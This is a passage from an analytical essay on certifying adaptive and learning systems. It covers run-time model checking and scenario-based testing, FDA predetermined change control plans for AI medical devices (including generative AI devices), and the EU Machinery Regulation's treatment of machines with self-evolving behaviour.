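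Someone also has to trust the programs that do the checking. For the interpreter, Calinescu and colleagues offer a suite of tests. For UPPAAL and PRISM, they make a "proven in use" argument, citing a long record of successful use and their own experience. Most of that record presumably comes from engineers at their desks, who can question a strange result before acting on it. Weyns and colleagues, who include Calinescu, accept that a model checker used at run time will need certification for that purpose. This seems manageable, since the checker stays the same while the system around it changes, and an authority could examine it once.

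A harder limitation to overcome is that the controller can choose only from the vehicle's 147 configurations, which engineers fixed in advance. Checking time grows exponentially with the number of parts. Six sensors at the same 21 speeds would give 1,323 configurations, but Calinescu and colleagues consider their version suitable for hundreds at most. They report that, for a similar vehicle, storing recent results and checking likely configurations ahead of time cut the average delay more than tenfold in many scenarios.

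The list does not have to be complete at the start. Weyns and colleagues discuss systems that discover new services while running, where part of the assurance can be done only once the missing component is known. The trading system could perhaps add a new provider this way, because its model needs only a reliability, a response time and a price. But if an AI agent writes itself a new tool, PRISM cannot analyse the tool until someone has modelled it. ENTRUST is a method for self-adaptive systems, and its guarantees do not apply to self-evolving ones.

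Weyns and colleagues count automatic learning as a source of uncertainty, because a system that learns from limited data may behave unpredictably. Engineers could treat a learned component like one of the vehicle's sensors and have the controller keep measuring its error rate. But the component may change substantially before there are enough results to show that its error rate is low.

### Testing the whole loop

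Another option is to test the controller and the controlled system together, without modelling either. *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* (Mandrioli and Maggio, 2021) runs the complete system many times under randomly chosen conditions and records the worst result. It then uses scenario theory, a branch of mathematics from control engineering, to calculate how likely a future run is to be worse.

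The calculation is the same as the one behind the rule of three, except that a result worse than the worst so far takes the place of a failure. It links the number of tests, the share of future runs that may be worse, and the confidence in that share. Testers can choose any two of these and solve for the third without knowing how the results are distributed.

One of the systems they tested was a simulated service for patients with chronic illnesses, which sends requests to several outside providers and has to handle their failures. The adaptive part gives each provider a weight between 1 and 1,000, adding 50 after each success and subtracting 50 after each failure. Providers with higher weights receive more requests. Mandrioli and Maggio varied the number and type of requests and the providers' reliability, and measured the average number of attempts per request in each run.

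The worst average in 500 runs was 2.081 attempts. This supports a guarantee, with 99.996% confidence, that at least 98% of future runs will do no worse. Half as many runs would have supported the same bound with 99.36% confidence. The guarantee sets no limit on how bad the remaining 2% of runs might be. The worst result so far stayed at 1.848 from the 117th run until the 226th, so a long stretch without a worse result did not mean that the runs had reached the true worst case.

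Certification needs a system that stays the same, and this approach partly provides that. The rule for changing the weights stays fixed even as the weights change, so each run is a new trial of the same rule. The approach also works for a learning algorithm. In another experiment, Mandrioli and Maggio used 160 sports videos to compare four ways of adjusting video compression frame by frame. One was a learning algorithm that usually repeated the best settings it had found so far but tried random ones 20% of the time. With 160 videos, they could claim with about 99% confidence that 97% of similar videos would turn out no worse than the worst in the sample. The claim requires independent runs, so it would not hold for an algorithm that carried what it learned from one video to the next.

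The test conditions also have to resemble those in use. Mandrioli and Maggio imagine a company that tests on videos of several resolutions but leaves out 1080p because it has tested higher and lower ones. For the learning method, the worst average overshoot in frame size was about 25,000 bytes without the 1080p videos and about 35,000 with them. Formulas cannot reveal such an omission, because they rest on the assumption that the tests are a random sample of what the system will meet.

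ENTRUST can respond to a fault that happened a second ago, but it relies on its model. Random testing runs the real software, but only before deployment, and its results apply only to conditions like those in the tests. A developer could use both, and include miscalibrated sensors among the random faults when testing the complete vehicle.

### Checking whether a certificate still applies

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues use "self-certification" to mean that a system checks whether it is still within the limits under which people certified it. They do not expect the system to certify itself again once it has left those limits, only to notice the problem, keep it from getting worse, and find out whether it can safely continue.

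In their design, a component called the "agent" makes the high-level decisions. It uses a safety model, which engineers derive from the original certification, and a self model, which describes the system's parts and how they should behave. Two other models cover its tasks and its interactions with people. Monitors compare what is happening with the safety model. Fisher and colleagues would at first write the monitors by hand, since extracting them automatically from long safety documents is likely to be extremely complex.

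In one example, a drone must send its flight status to its operator at least once a second. The self model includes the rule that the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor infers that the drone can no longer send and reports a safety violation. The agent then searches for a way to continue, and makes an emergency landing if there is none.

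The monitor's conclusion does not follow from the rule. A broken antenna means that the drone has lost sending *or* receiving, so it may still be able to send. Fisher and colleagues allow for this at the next step, where the agent may discover that sending still works and that the drone is within its limits after all. This false alarm is fairly harmless, but a similar error in the other direction would let the drone keep flying without contact. Fisher and colleagues also raise the harder case of a sensor that delivers wrong data at the normal rate, which the agent might recognise if its self model describes what the data should look like.

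Fisher and colleagues had not yet built this system. Like ENTRUST, it develops Rushby's idea of moving part of the safety argument to run time. But ENTRUST produces new evidence for a new configuration, while this design only detects that the old evidence may no longer apply. This makes the design less ambitious but easier to combine with existing certification, because the authority's original judgement stays in force and the system never extends its own permission.

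### The position of regulators

Neither group reports that a regulator has accepted an assurance case completed at run time. Calinescu and colleagues wrote that they needed industrial evidence from real-world trials before approaching a regulator, and that ENTRUST had not been through such trials. Industrial partners were using the method to plan future projects, but the published results come from two prototypes that the researchers built and tested themselves.

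To accept such a case, an authority would have to approve the method in advance: the requirements, the model, the checker, the list of configurations and the fallback. The system would then complete each new version of the argument without anyone outside seeing it first. In effect, the authority would certify the procedure, and the completed arguments would be records of its use.

Regulators can also permit adaptation without relying on such arguments. According to Calinescu and colleagues, British aviation rules allowed small unmanned aircraft to adapt functions such as power management and collision avoidance while flying. The aircraft could weigh no more than 20 kilograms and had to stay within sight of a human operator.

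## Medical devices and change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves procedures for changing some medical software before the manufacturer makes the changes. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make later and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. In the FDA's published examples, the manufacturer's staff carry out the procedure, so people still see the test results before a new version reaches patients.

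### How the plans became law

US device regulation is also designed for products that stay largely the same in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. How much a manufacturer can change before it has to apply again depends on how the device reached the market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, and afterwards the manufacturer generally has to apply again for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Many lower-risk devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate" already on the market. For these devices, a change needs a new submission only if it could *significantly* affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in what the device is for. A third route, De Novo classification, is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no predicate.

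Retraining software on more patients' data can cross these thresholds even if it improves the device. In April 2019 the FDA therefore proposed change plans in a discussion paper on machine-learning software. The proposal drew on risk categories from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had provided for them, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington.

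In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve plans for future device changes by adding section 515C to the main US statute on food, drugs and devices. If a change is consistent with an approved plan, the manufacturer doesn't need the new application that the change would otherwise require. The FDA may set performance requirements for changes under the plan, require suitable labelling, and require notification if the device doesn't work as the plan intended.

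The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. The version reissued in August 2025 (FDA, 2025) recommends the same three-part plan. Although the guidance is only advice, an authorised plan is legally binding. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

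### What a plan contains

The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific, testable changes. A change might improve accuracy through retraining, let the software accept images from another make of scanner, or adapt it to a group of patients for whom there was previously too little data. The device must keep its intended use.

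The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers where new data will come from, what could trigger retraining and how staff will do it, which tests the new version must pass, and how the update will reach users. Each change in the description must be matched to specific methods in the protocol, so a general promise to test all the changes is not enough.

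In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change by comparing the device with that change to the device without any changes. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them. Suppose a manufacturer tests a new scanner with the old model and a retrained model with the old scanner, and finds no problems. The new scanner and the retrained model could still perform badly together, because the retrained model was never trained or tested on images from the new scanner.

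### An alarm for intensive care

One of the guidance's hypothetical devices monitors patients in intensive care. Its AI model analyzes signals from a bedside monitor, such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and the device sounds an alarm when the model detects a pattern that marks the start of physiological instability. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data so that the device raises fewer false alarms without missing many more real emergencies.

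The plan therefore has two acceptance criteria. The false alarm rate must fall by a statistically significant amount. Sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the device detects, must not fall below the original device's by more than an agreed margin, which is checked with a non-inferiority test.

The manufacturer then needs fresh data, divided into separate sets for training the model, choosing between candidate versions and testing the final one. Under the guidance, test data should represent the patients and hospitals the device is meant for, and should generally come from several sites that supplied none of the training data. The developers should not have access to the test set while they work on the model. The protocol also has to specify a reference standard, the best available way of establishing each patient's true condition. For this alarm, that might be a panel of doctors who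 review the records and decide when each patient became unstable.

The FDA gives the original sensitivity as "y%" and the margin as "z%", so some invented numbers will help. Suppose the original device detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The new version then has to show that its true sensitivity is at least 87%. If it detects a share *p* of the *n* episodes in the test set, an approximate lower confidence limit is

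*p* − 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the new version detects 1,780 of 2,000 episodes, *p* is 89% and the lower limit is about 87.6%, so it passes. If it detects 445 of 500, *p* is again 89%, but the limit falls to about 86.3% and it fails. The smaller test leaves too much room for the true figure to be below 87%. (This calculation treats the original 90% as exact and the episodes as independent of one another.)

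A margin of 3 points would let missed episodes rise from 100 in every thousand to 130, an increase of 30%. That may be worth accepting if nurses respond faster when there are fewer false alarms, but neither criterion measures whether they do.

If the new version fails a criterion, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may rerun the test only if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, as would presumably be the case with a corrupted data file. But the manufacturer conducts the investigation, and a team that tests often enough may eventually pass by luck. The FDA also wants manufacturers that plan to reuse a test set to explain how they will prevent their developers from learning too much about its contents.

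If the version passes both criteria, the manufacturer updates the labelling with the new performance figures, tells users about the change and releases the version. It does not send the FDA a new application, but it still has to produce the evidence one would have contained, which it keeps in its own records.

The guidance also describes a change to this alarm that the plan would not cover. After another round of retraining, the model can predict instability before it begins, with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer would need a new submission, because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions. An early warning could also lead doctors to treat a patient who is still stable, and nobody has assessed that risk.

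A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't follow the method the plan specifies. In another example, software recommends ventilator settings, and the plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The manufacturer retrains the model but can't use the reference standard it had specified, so it uses a different one. The manufacturer would need a new submission even though the FDA had agreed to the change itself.

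### Which version is the baseline

The alarm's sensitivity has to stay within 3 points of the *original* device. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each lower sensitivity by almost 3 points, taking it from 90% to about 75%. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one, which stops the decline within a single plan.

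Congress dealt with a similar problem between manufacturers in section 515C. A competitor that uses the alarm as its predicate must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, not with an updated version that the FDA has never reviewed.

The protection is weaker when the manufacturer later applies for a change outside the plan. The FDA asks for a summary of the updates so far and the device's current performance, but does not plan to reassess whether those updates were adequate. Once the FDA has cleared the updated device, other manufacturers can use that version as a predicate. A new plan might also treat the updated device as the "original". An alarm that had slipped to 88% could then be given a new floor of 85%. Reviewers could prevent this by also asking for the first version's figures.

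### Who sets the numbers

The FDA has no general limit on how much accuracy a device may lose in an update. The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria and has to explain the clinical reasons for them. Reviewers can ask for changes, and the FDA expects some back and forth while manufacturers gain experience with the plans. If the manufacturer and the FDA can't agree, the agency may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan, but significant changes will then need new submissions.

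Aviation authorities, by contrast, apply the same failure-rate target to every large airliner. A single number would be hard to justify for medical software. Besides the intensive-care alarm, the guidance describes software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The same loss of sensitivity would be much more serious for the alarm, because perhaps nobody will come if it misses an emergency, while the radiologist will still see an X-ray that the software fails to flag, only later.

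The disadvantage is that similar products could end up with different margins, and outsiders may have trouble finding out. The FDA recommends that public summaries of a device describe the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements that an update must meet and how users will learn of updates. But it doesn't require this, and manufacturers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A hospital might not be able to find out how many more emergencies the next version of its alarm is allowed to miss.

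De Novo devices may come closer to having a common standard. When the FDA authorises the first device of a new type, it can write "special controls", requirements that apply to the whole type. It expects to do this for AI devices with change plans, and the controls may include requirements for the plans themselves. Even then, the first manufacturer's proposal would probably strongly influence the requirements for later manufacturers.

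### Automatic changes and local changes

A plan must state whether each change will be automatic or manual. In an automatic change, which the guidance also calls continuous learning, the software puts the new version into use by itself. A change is manual if any step requires a person to act, review or decide. A plan must also distinguish changes that reach every device on the market from local ones, which differ between hospitals or patients. The two distinctions are independent. The change in the guidance's ventilator example is manual and local because the manufacturer retrains the model, checks it against patients' outcomes and adverse events, and releases it only at the hospitals concerned.

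The FDA is cautious about automatic changes. It "will consider" plans that include them, but notes that they are more complex and suggests that manufacturers set limits on what the software may change. In all six of the guidance's examples, the manufacturer makes and tests the change, so the guidance permits learning in use in principle but gives no example of how a manufacturer could get it approved.

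One of the six devices does adjust itself, in a more limited way. It helps staff take ultrasound images of the shoulder, highlights possible abnormalities and automatically changes the scanner's settings during the examination to improve the images. The model that chooses the settings changes only when the manufacturer retrains it, so the device is self-adaptive but not self-evolving. Testers can therefore examine its whole rule for choosing settings before release.

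Automating the tests as well would be difficult for many devices. To check that a new version of the intensive-care alarm is still sensitive enough, somebody has to establish which patients really became unstable. If this takes a panel of doctors, the device can't safely update every night. Another program could do the labelling, but then the safety of each update would depend on that program. Automatic changes are easier to defend where the correct answer soon becomes available without anyone's judgement, as with software that predicts a blood test result the laboratory will report within hours.

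When hospitals change a device locally, each version needs separate evidence. Suppose 20 hospitals each record 100 suitable test episodes. One shared version of the alarm, tested on all 2,000, could pass with a sensitivity of 89%, as in the earlier calculation. If every hospital had its own version, each version could be tested on only 100 episodes and would have to detect more than 90% of them just to show that it was not much worse than the original. Local learning may help most in hospitals with unusual patients, but these hospitals often have the least data to check it.

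### Unforeseen changes and weak monitoring

Critics could object that the plans cover only what the manufacturer foresaw. In one example from the guidance, the plan for software that examines skin lesions allows it to run on other phones if their cameras meet a minimum specification. The plan doesn't cover a heat-sensing camera or a version for patients to use without a doctor. In the feeding-tube example, the manufacturer finds that it can train the software to detect a collapsed lung just as accurately. This change could help patients, but it needs a new submission.

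The restriction is reasonable, because accuracy alone doesn't show that a new function is safe. Radiologists might pay less attention to images that the software had not flagged for a collapsed lung, and the original review would not have considered this. The manufacturer can apply to add the function, and the FDA intends to focus its review on what has changed most. This limits the extra work for a company that wants to add one new function a year, but the plan would be of little use for software that gains new abilities every week.

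The plan also doesn't fully determine the effects of the changes it covers. It specifies the purpose of a change and the tests the result must pass, but a retrained model may produce quite different results for individual patients even as its average accuracy improves. An alarm could become better for most adults and worse for those with pacemakers. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to identify high-risk subgroups and test the model's performance on them separately. This helps only with subgroups that someone has identified, and only if the test set includes enough patients from them.

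Monitoring after release could catch some of the remaining problems, but the guidance contains few firm requirements. The FDA expects manufacturers to follow safety and performance over time. In its detailed questions, the agency asks whether there is a plan for monitoring performance in real use and, "if not, why is it not necessary?" A manufacturer could apparently answer with a good reason for not monitoring. The agency also asks whether the manufacturer will be able to return devices to an earlier version. The statute goes further by letting the agency require notification when a device doesn't work as its plan intended, but somebody has to notice the failure first. A wrong diagnosis may never appear in an adverse event report if the doctor doesn't know that the software contributed to it.

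Defenders of the plans can reply that testing before release is the more reliable check, because a sequestered test set comes with correct answers, which are often missing in everyday use. I expect this to hold for a device that changes twice a year and does one narrow task, but it is much less convincing for software that can respond to almost any question.

### Generative AI devices

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on devices that use generative AI, such as the language models behind chatbots. The paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), nobody can test every input to these devices because they accept open-ended questions and may answer similar ones differently. The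 devices also change whenever someone alters the underlying model, its instructions, its safety filters or the user interface.

The FDA is considering an assessment modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. Examiners test doctors on a range of skills rather than on every case that might come up. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements that a device's benchmark tests might cover. They include recognising an emergency in time, staying within the device's purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, calculating doses by weight, and understanding different dialects. A device that can take actions would also be tested on whether it stops for human approval before an irreversible step.

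"Clinical confirmation" under realistic conditions follows the benchmarks. For a low-risk device, this might mean running it on old patient records. The manufacturer could also let the device work alongside doctors without showing them its answers, use actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a full clinical study. The evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

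The same assessment could serve as a baseline for later changes. After an update, the manufacturer would repeat the tests and compare the scores, possibly under a change plan. The manufacturer would then have less need to foresee each change, because the tests measure what the device can do, not which part of it has changed. But the benchmarks would have to catch problems that nobody anticipated. Public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data or become so easy that every device scores near the top. The FDA's paper acknowledges both problems.

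Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that acceptance criteria should follow from a device's design requirements, but that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write such requirements for software whose answers vary. She thinks this question should arguably come before the choice of tests. For example, a pass mark of 95% on emergency recognition means little until someone has decided which emergencies the device must never miss.

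### When another company changes the model

A change plan depends on the manufacturer knowing when its device changes. But many generative AI devices run on a model that another company owns and hosts. If that company replaces the model, patients may get different advice even though the manufacturer has done nothing to trigger its own tests.

According to Covington, the FDA would hold the manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device. The agency also asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates. Contracts could require advance notice, and technical controls could keep the device on a fixed version until the manufacturer has tested the next one. A fixed version is safer, but it lasts only as long as the model's owner keeps it running. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring medical software to market, suggested repeating a performance test every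 night. The test would detect an unannounced change only if it affected something being tested, and only after the new model had started answering patients.

The discussion paper also proposes voluntary "master files", in which a developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model's training data, its known weaknesses and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. The developer may have little reason to take part, since medical devices could be a small share of its business, and filing would not authorise its model for any medical use.

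### More monitoring in exchange for less testing

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might periodically rerun the benchmarks against the original pass marks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, whose clients would save money under this approach, supports it, arguing that a study before release measures only one version and that monitoring can find failures nobody predicted.

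The argument is strongest for devices that change often, because evidence gathered before release soon goes out of date. But monitoring finds a failure only after the device has exposed patients to it, and monitoring was already the least demanding part of the existing plans. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. She adds that the new controls may require legal powers that the agency doesn't have. Without a duty to monitor and a quick way to withdraw a bad version, patients would face more uncertainty with little benefit.

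The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the proposed approach to risk but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. The FDA (2026) announcement of the paper quoted the agency's device director, Michelle Tarver, who hopes the resulting approach could become a model for regulators elsewhere.

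Congress may choose a different method. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a draft from Senator Bill Cassidy that would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. Reviewers could then consider changes that manufacturers had not anticipated in a plan, using evidence from the new version itself. They would also have to keep up with manufacturers' release schedules, which change plans were meant to make unnecessary.

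## Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour" in EU law

Under a change plan, the FDA reads a description of each change before the manufacturer makes it. EU machinery law limits what a machine may learn and requires an outside assessor to examine some learning machines before they go on sale, but it does not require manufacturers to describe each change in advance.

The rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the regulation never uses the word "robot". Robots will still normally count as machinery unless an exclusion applies, such as those for cars and many household appliances.

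The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) gave several reasons for replacing the directive, including that software updates could change a machine's behaviour after its sale and that manufacturers might not be able to assess all the risks of machine learning beforehand.

### Which machines need an outside assessor

Manufacturers of most machinery check their own products against the law and then attach the CE mark. Manufacturers of machinery in the six categories in Part A of the regulation's first annex must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), these categories carry a higher risk. Four are conventional: drive shafts that connect tractors to other machines, the guards for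 those shafts, lifts for servicing vehicles, and cartridge-powered tools such as some nail guns.

The other two concern learning. The first covers safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and perform their safety functions "using machine learning approaches". The second covers machines with such systems built in, for which the notified body has to assess only the learning system. A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A robot that learns a quicker way to stack boxes therefore stays outside Part A if something other than the learning system protects the people around it.

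The Commission can change the list. Under Article 6(7), a category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk, judged by the probability and severity of harm, and meets at least one of four conditions:

- No harmonised standards or common specifications cover the relevant safety requirements. (A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gets a legal presumption that its product complies.)
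- Similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that remain after the usual precautions.
- Manufacturers keep applying the standards wrongly, and inspections have not solved the problem.
- Existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for a new kind of machine or technology.

Learning safety systems fit the first and last conditions. The other two depend on a record of repeated accidents or of wrongly applied standards, which a new technology doesn't have. If good standards and reliable assessment methods appeared, the Commission could move these systems to Part B of the list. Products in Part B need an outside assessor only if the manufacturer has not fully applied harmonised standards, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Gowling WLG.

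### Limits on what a machine may learn

Annex III contains the safety requirements. In the risk assessment, the manufacturer must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, and must set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this explicitly applies while the machine is learning.

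Self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy must also have control systems that prevent them from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space", and someone must be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe. Their software-based safety systems must record data about safety decisions, which must remain available for a year. For machinery in general, a log of interventions and uploaded safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. Both sets of records serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies.

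A robot arm at a packing station might learn to slow down near people. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the arm's full speed is 2 metres per second, and at that speed it needs half a second to detect a person and stop. In that time a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres and the arm covers at most 1 metre, so the arm has to start reacting when the person is at least 1.8 metres away. At half a metre per second, it might detect the person and stop in 0.2 seconds, and 0.42 metres would be enough.

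After some months, the arm has learned that most people who come within 1.8 metres are only walking past. It begins to stay at full speed until they are 1.2 metres away, and packs more boxes. But someone who turns towards the arm could reach it before it stops, so the manufacturer must prevent this change. The simplest way is to program the safe distances as fixed limits. The arm may then learn to slow down earlier, perhaps for people carrying heavy loads, but not later.

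This is the same arrangement as a certified backup in flight control, and it depends on detecting where people are. If an ordinary laser scanner measures the distance, the fixed limits protect people whatever the arm learns, and the learned part arguably doesn't ensure a safety function. If a learning camera system measures it instead, the system might learn to treat tall trolleys as harmless and begin to miss people walking behind them. The arm may then hit someone at full speed, even though it has kept to its task and movement space and nobody has altered a speed limit.

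The movement limit is easy to enforce because engineers can test it with a tape measure. To enforce the ban on hazardous changes, somebody has to recognise such a change in a trained network. The manufacturer intended the camera to learn about trolleys, but might not have foreseen what else it would learn. The duty to assess risks covers only what was foreseeable, but the ban on hazardous changes has no such limit, so a manufacturer could be responsible for preventing a change that its risk assessment did not have to mention.

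The records also might not show when the problem began. If the arm injures someone after 14 months, it may already have deleted the records of its decisions from the first two months. The five-year log covers uploaded software, so it doesn't include changes the arm makes to its own weights. Another provision requires machinery to collect evidence of modifications to its installed software. This might cover learned changes, but the provision sets no retention period for the evidence.

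The regulation sets no numerical limits on behaviour, such as how close the arm may come to a person or how often its camera may overlook one. EU product law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, so that engineers can choose different technical solutions. But EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, reports that harmonised standards on AI under the regulation are not yet available. For now, the manufacturer and the notified body have to agree on suitable figures in each case.

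### When learning counts as a modification

EU law also sets a threshold for change. The person responsible for a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new assessment. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

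The camera's mistake about trolleys would probably not meet this definition. The manufacturer planned for the camera to learn, and the remedy would be to retrain it or restore an earlier version. The arm would violate the safety requirements without reaching the threshold for a new assessment. Some market surveillance authorities had wanted a broader rule, according to the European Commission's proposal. They thought a machine should need a new assessment and CE mark after any unforeseen software update that affected safety. (The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own rule on planned changes.)

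### The dispute over frozen models

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Most machine-learning systems in machinery learn during development and then stay fixed, so the number of systems the term covers depends heavily on whether it includes these.

Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and certification, thinks "self-evolving behaviour" depends on a system's capacity for adaptive behaviour, regardless of when the learning took place. On this reading, a frozen neural network that detects faults in a machine would count, because its responses to unfamiliar situations come from training and are hard to predict. Gowling WLG reaches a similar conclusion and says that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need a notified body.

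TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of German inspection companies, takes the opposite view in its *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026). It says the AI-specific requirements do not cover fully trained systems, which it considers especially important in practice. It was arguing at the time that machinery should remain under the AI Act, and a large gap in the machinery rules helped its case. Both organisations have a commercial interest in outside testing, even though they interpret the word differently.

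The wording favours the narrow reading. If every trained model were self-evolving, the phrase "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough on its own. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* also treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. Mahler's example of "self-learning" machinery is a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles through experience. The duty to consider an "intended evolution" that is foreseeable at sale also makes most sense if the evolution happens after the sale.

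Technical usage is consistent with this. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) counts an update as self-evolution only if it comes from the robot's own experience or feedback, it lasts, and the robot has some means of starting the process itself. A frozen model meets none of these conditions.

The history of the law is less clear. The European Commission's memorandum gave "machinery embedding AI systems, which fulfil a safety function" as an example of a new high-risk category. That wording would have included frozen models. Legislators may have replaced it with "self-evolving behaviour" to narrow the category. But they may only have wanted to avoid the term "AI" before the AI Act defined it, and Mahler thinks the new wording was meant to avoid a fixed definition.

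Intertek's best argument, which rests on the law's purpose, is that a frozen camera system can overlook a person behind a trolley just as a learning one can, and that risk assessment is uncertain for both. This is a good reason to examine frozen systems carefully. But continued learning adds a separate problem, and a law could reasonably treat the two kinds of system differently because the assessor's results may no longer describe a learning machine a month later.

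Under the broad reading, a notified body would have to assess a packing arm with a frozen camera system if the system protects people. The same would apply to many other products, which would give manufacturers a reason to avoid machine learning even where it detected people better than older sensors. Under the narrow reading, the manufacturer could carry out the assessment of the arm, because robot arms are on neither part of the list.

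The same frozen camera system could need assessment by a notified body when a supplier sells it separately, but not when a robot manufacturer builds it into an arm. Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", so without harmonised standards for the AI, the supplier would probably need a notified body.

The narrow reading would also encourage manufacturers to retrain models at their own premises. A company could collect recordings from its robots, use them to train a new model every month and send it to the robots. Each model would stay frozen until the next update. The robots' behaviour might change more than if they learned on site, but they would not count as self-evolving. Planned updates would not count as substantial modifications either. Retraining this way is still safer than unsupervised learning if the company tests each model properly, but the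 regulation doesn't specify the test.

### Missing guidance and the 2026 amendment

The Commission's guide to the regulation should help settle the dispute, although it will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, editors began work in January 2025 and assigned one of five subgroups to explain AI safety functions. In April 2026, the expert group on machinery made AI and cybersecurity the priorities.

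In October 2026, the editorial group had still not fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions. On 5 November, about 11 weeks before the regulation starts to apply, the expert group endorsed four other chapters, which cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The cybersecurity chapter explains the five-year log of software versions but not the ban on hazardous learned changes. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reported that the complete guide was due by the end of the year.

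The requirements are going to change. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly, to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the machinery regulation. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reproduces the new text, under which the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI systems to the machinery regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on such systems and apply by 2 August 2028.

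Until standards for AI in machinery exist, a high-risk AI system that complies with harmonised standards made for the AI Act will be presumed to meet the machinery regulation's requirements for such systems. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that standards cannot create protections that the legislation doesn't guarantee, and calls the wait for machinery standards a "two-year limbo".

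Social Europe gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. The objection is only partly right, because the regulation already requires self-evolving systems to record their safety decisions. But if the forklift's model is frozen and the narrow reading is correct, that requirement doesn't apply, and investigators could be left without a record.

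TÜV AI.Lab warned in March 2026 that removing whole sectors from the AI Act would leave them without AI rules for five to ten years at best. It added that full replacement rules might never come, because Parliament's proposal did not oblige anyone to write them. For machinery, the final amendment requires replacement rules by a deadline. If the Commission meets that deadline, the gap after January 2027 will last about 18 months.

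Whether the new requirements apply may still depend on the old dispute. They will cover AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. For products such as machinery, that classification depends, as Mahler notes, on whether the product needs outside assessment by a notified body. If frozen models are not self-evolving, many of those that manufacturers build into their own machines may be exempt from both the assessment and the 2028 requirements.

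### Failure rates for machine safety

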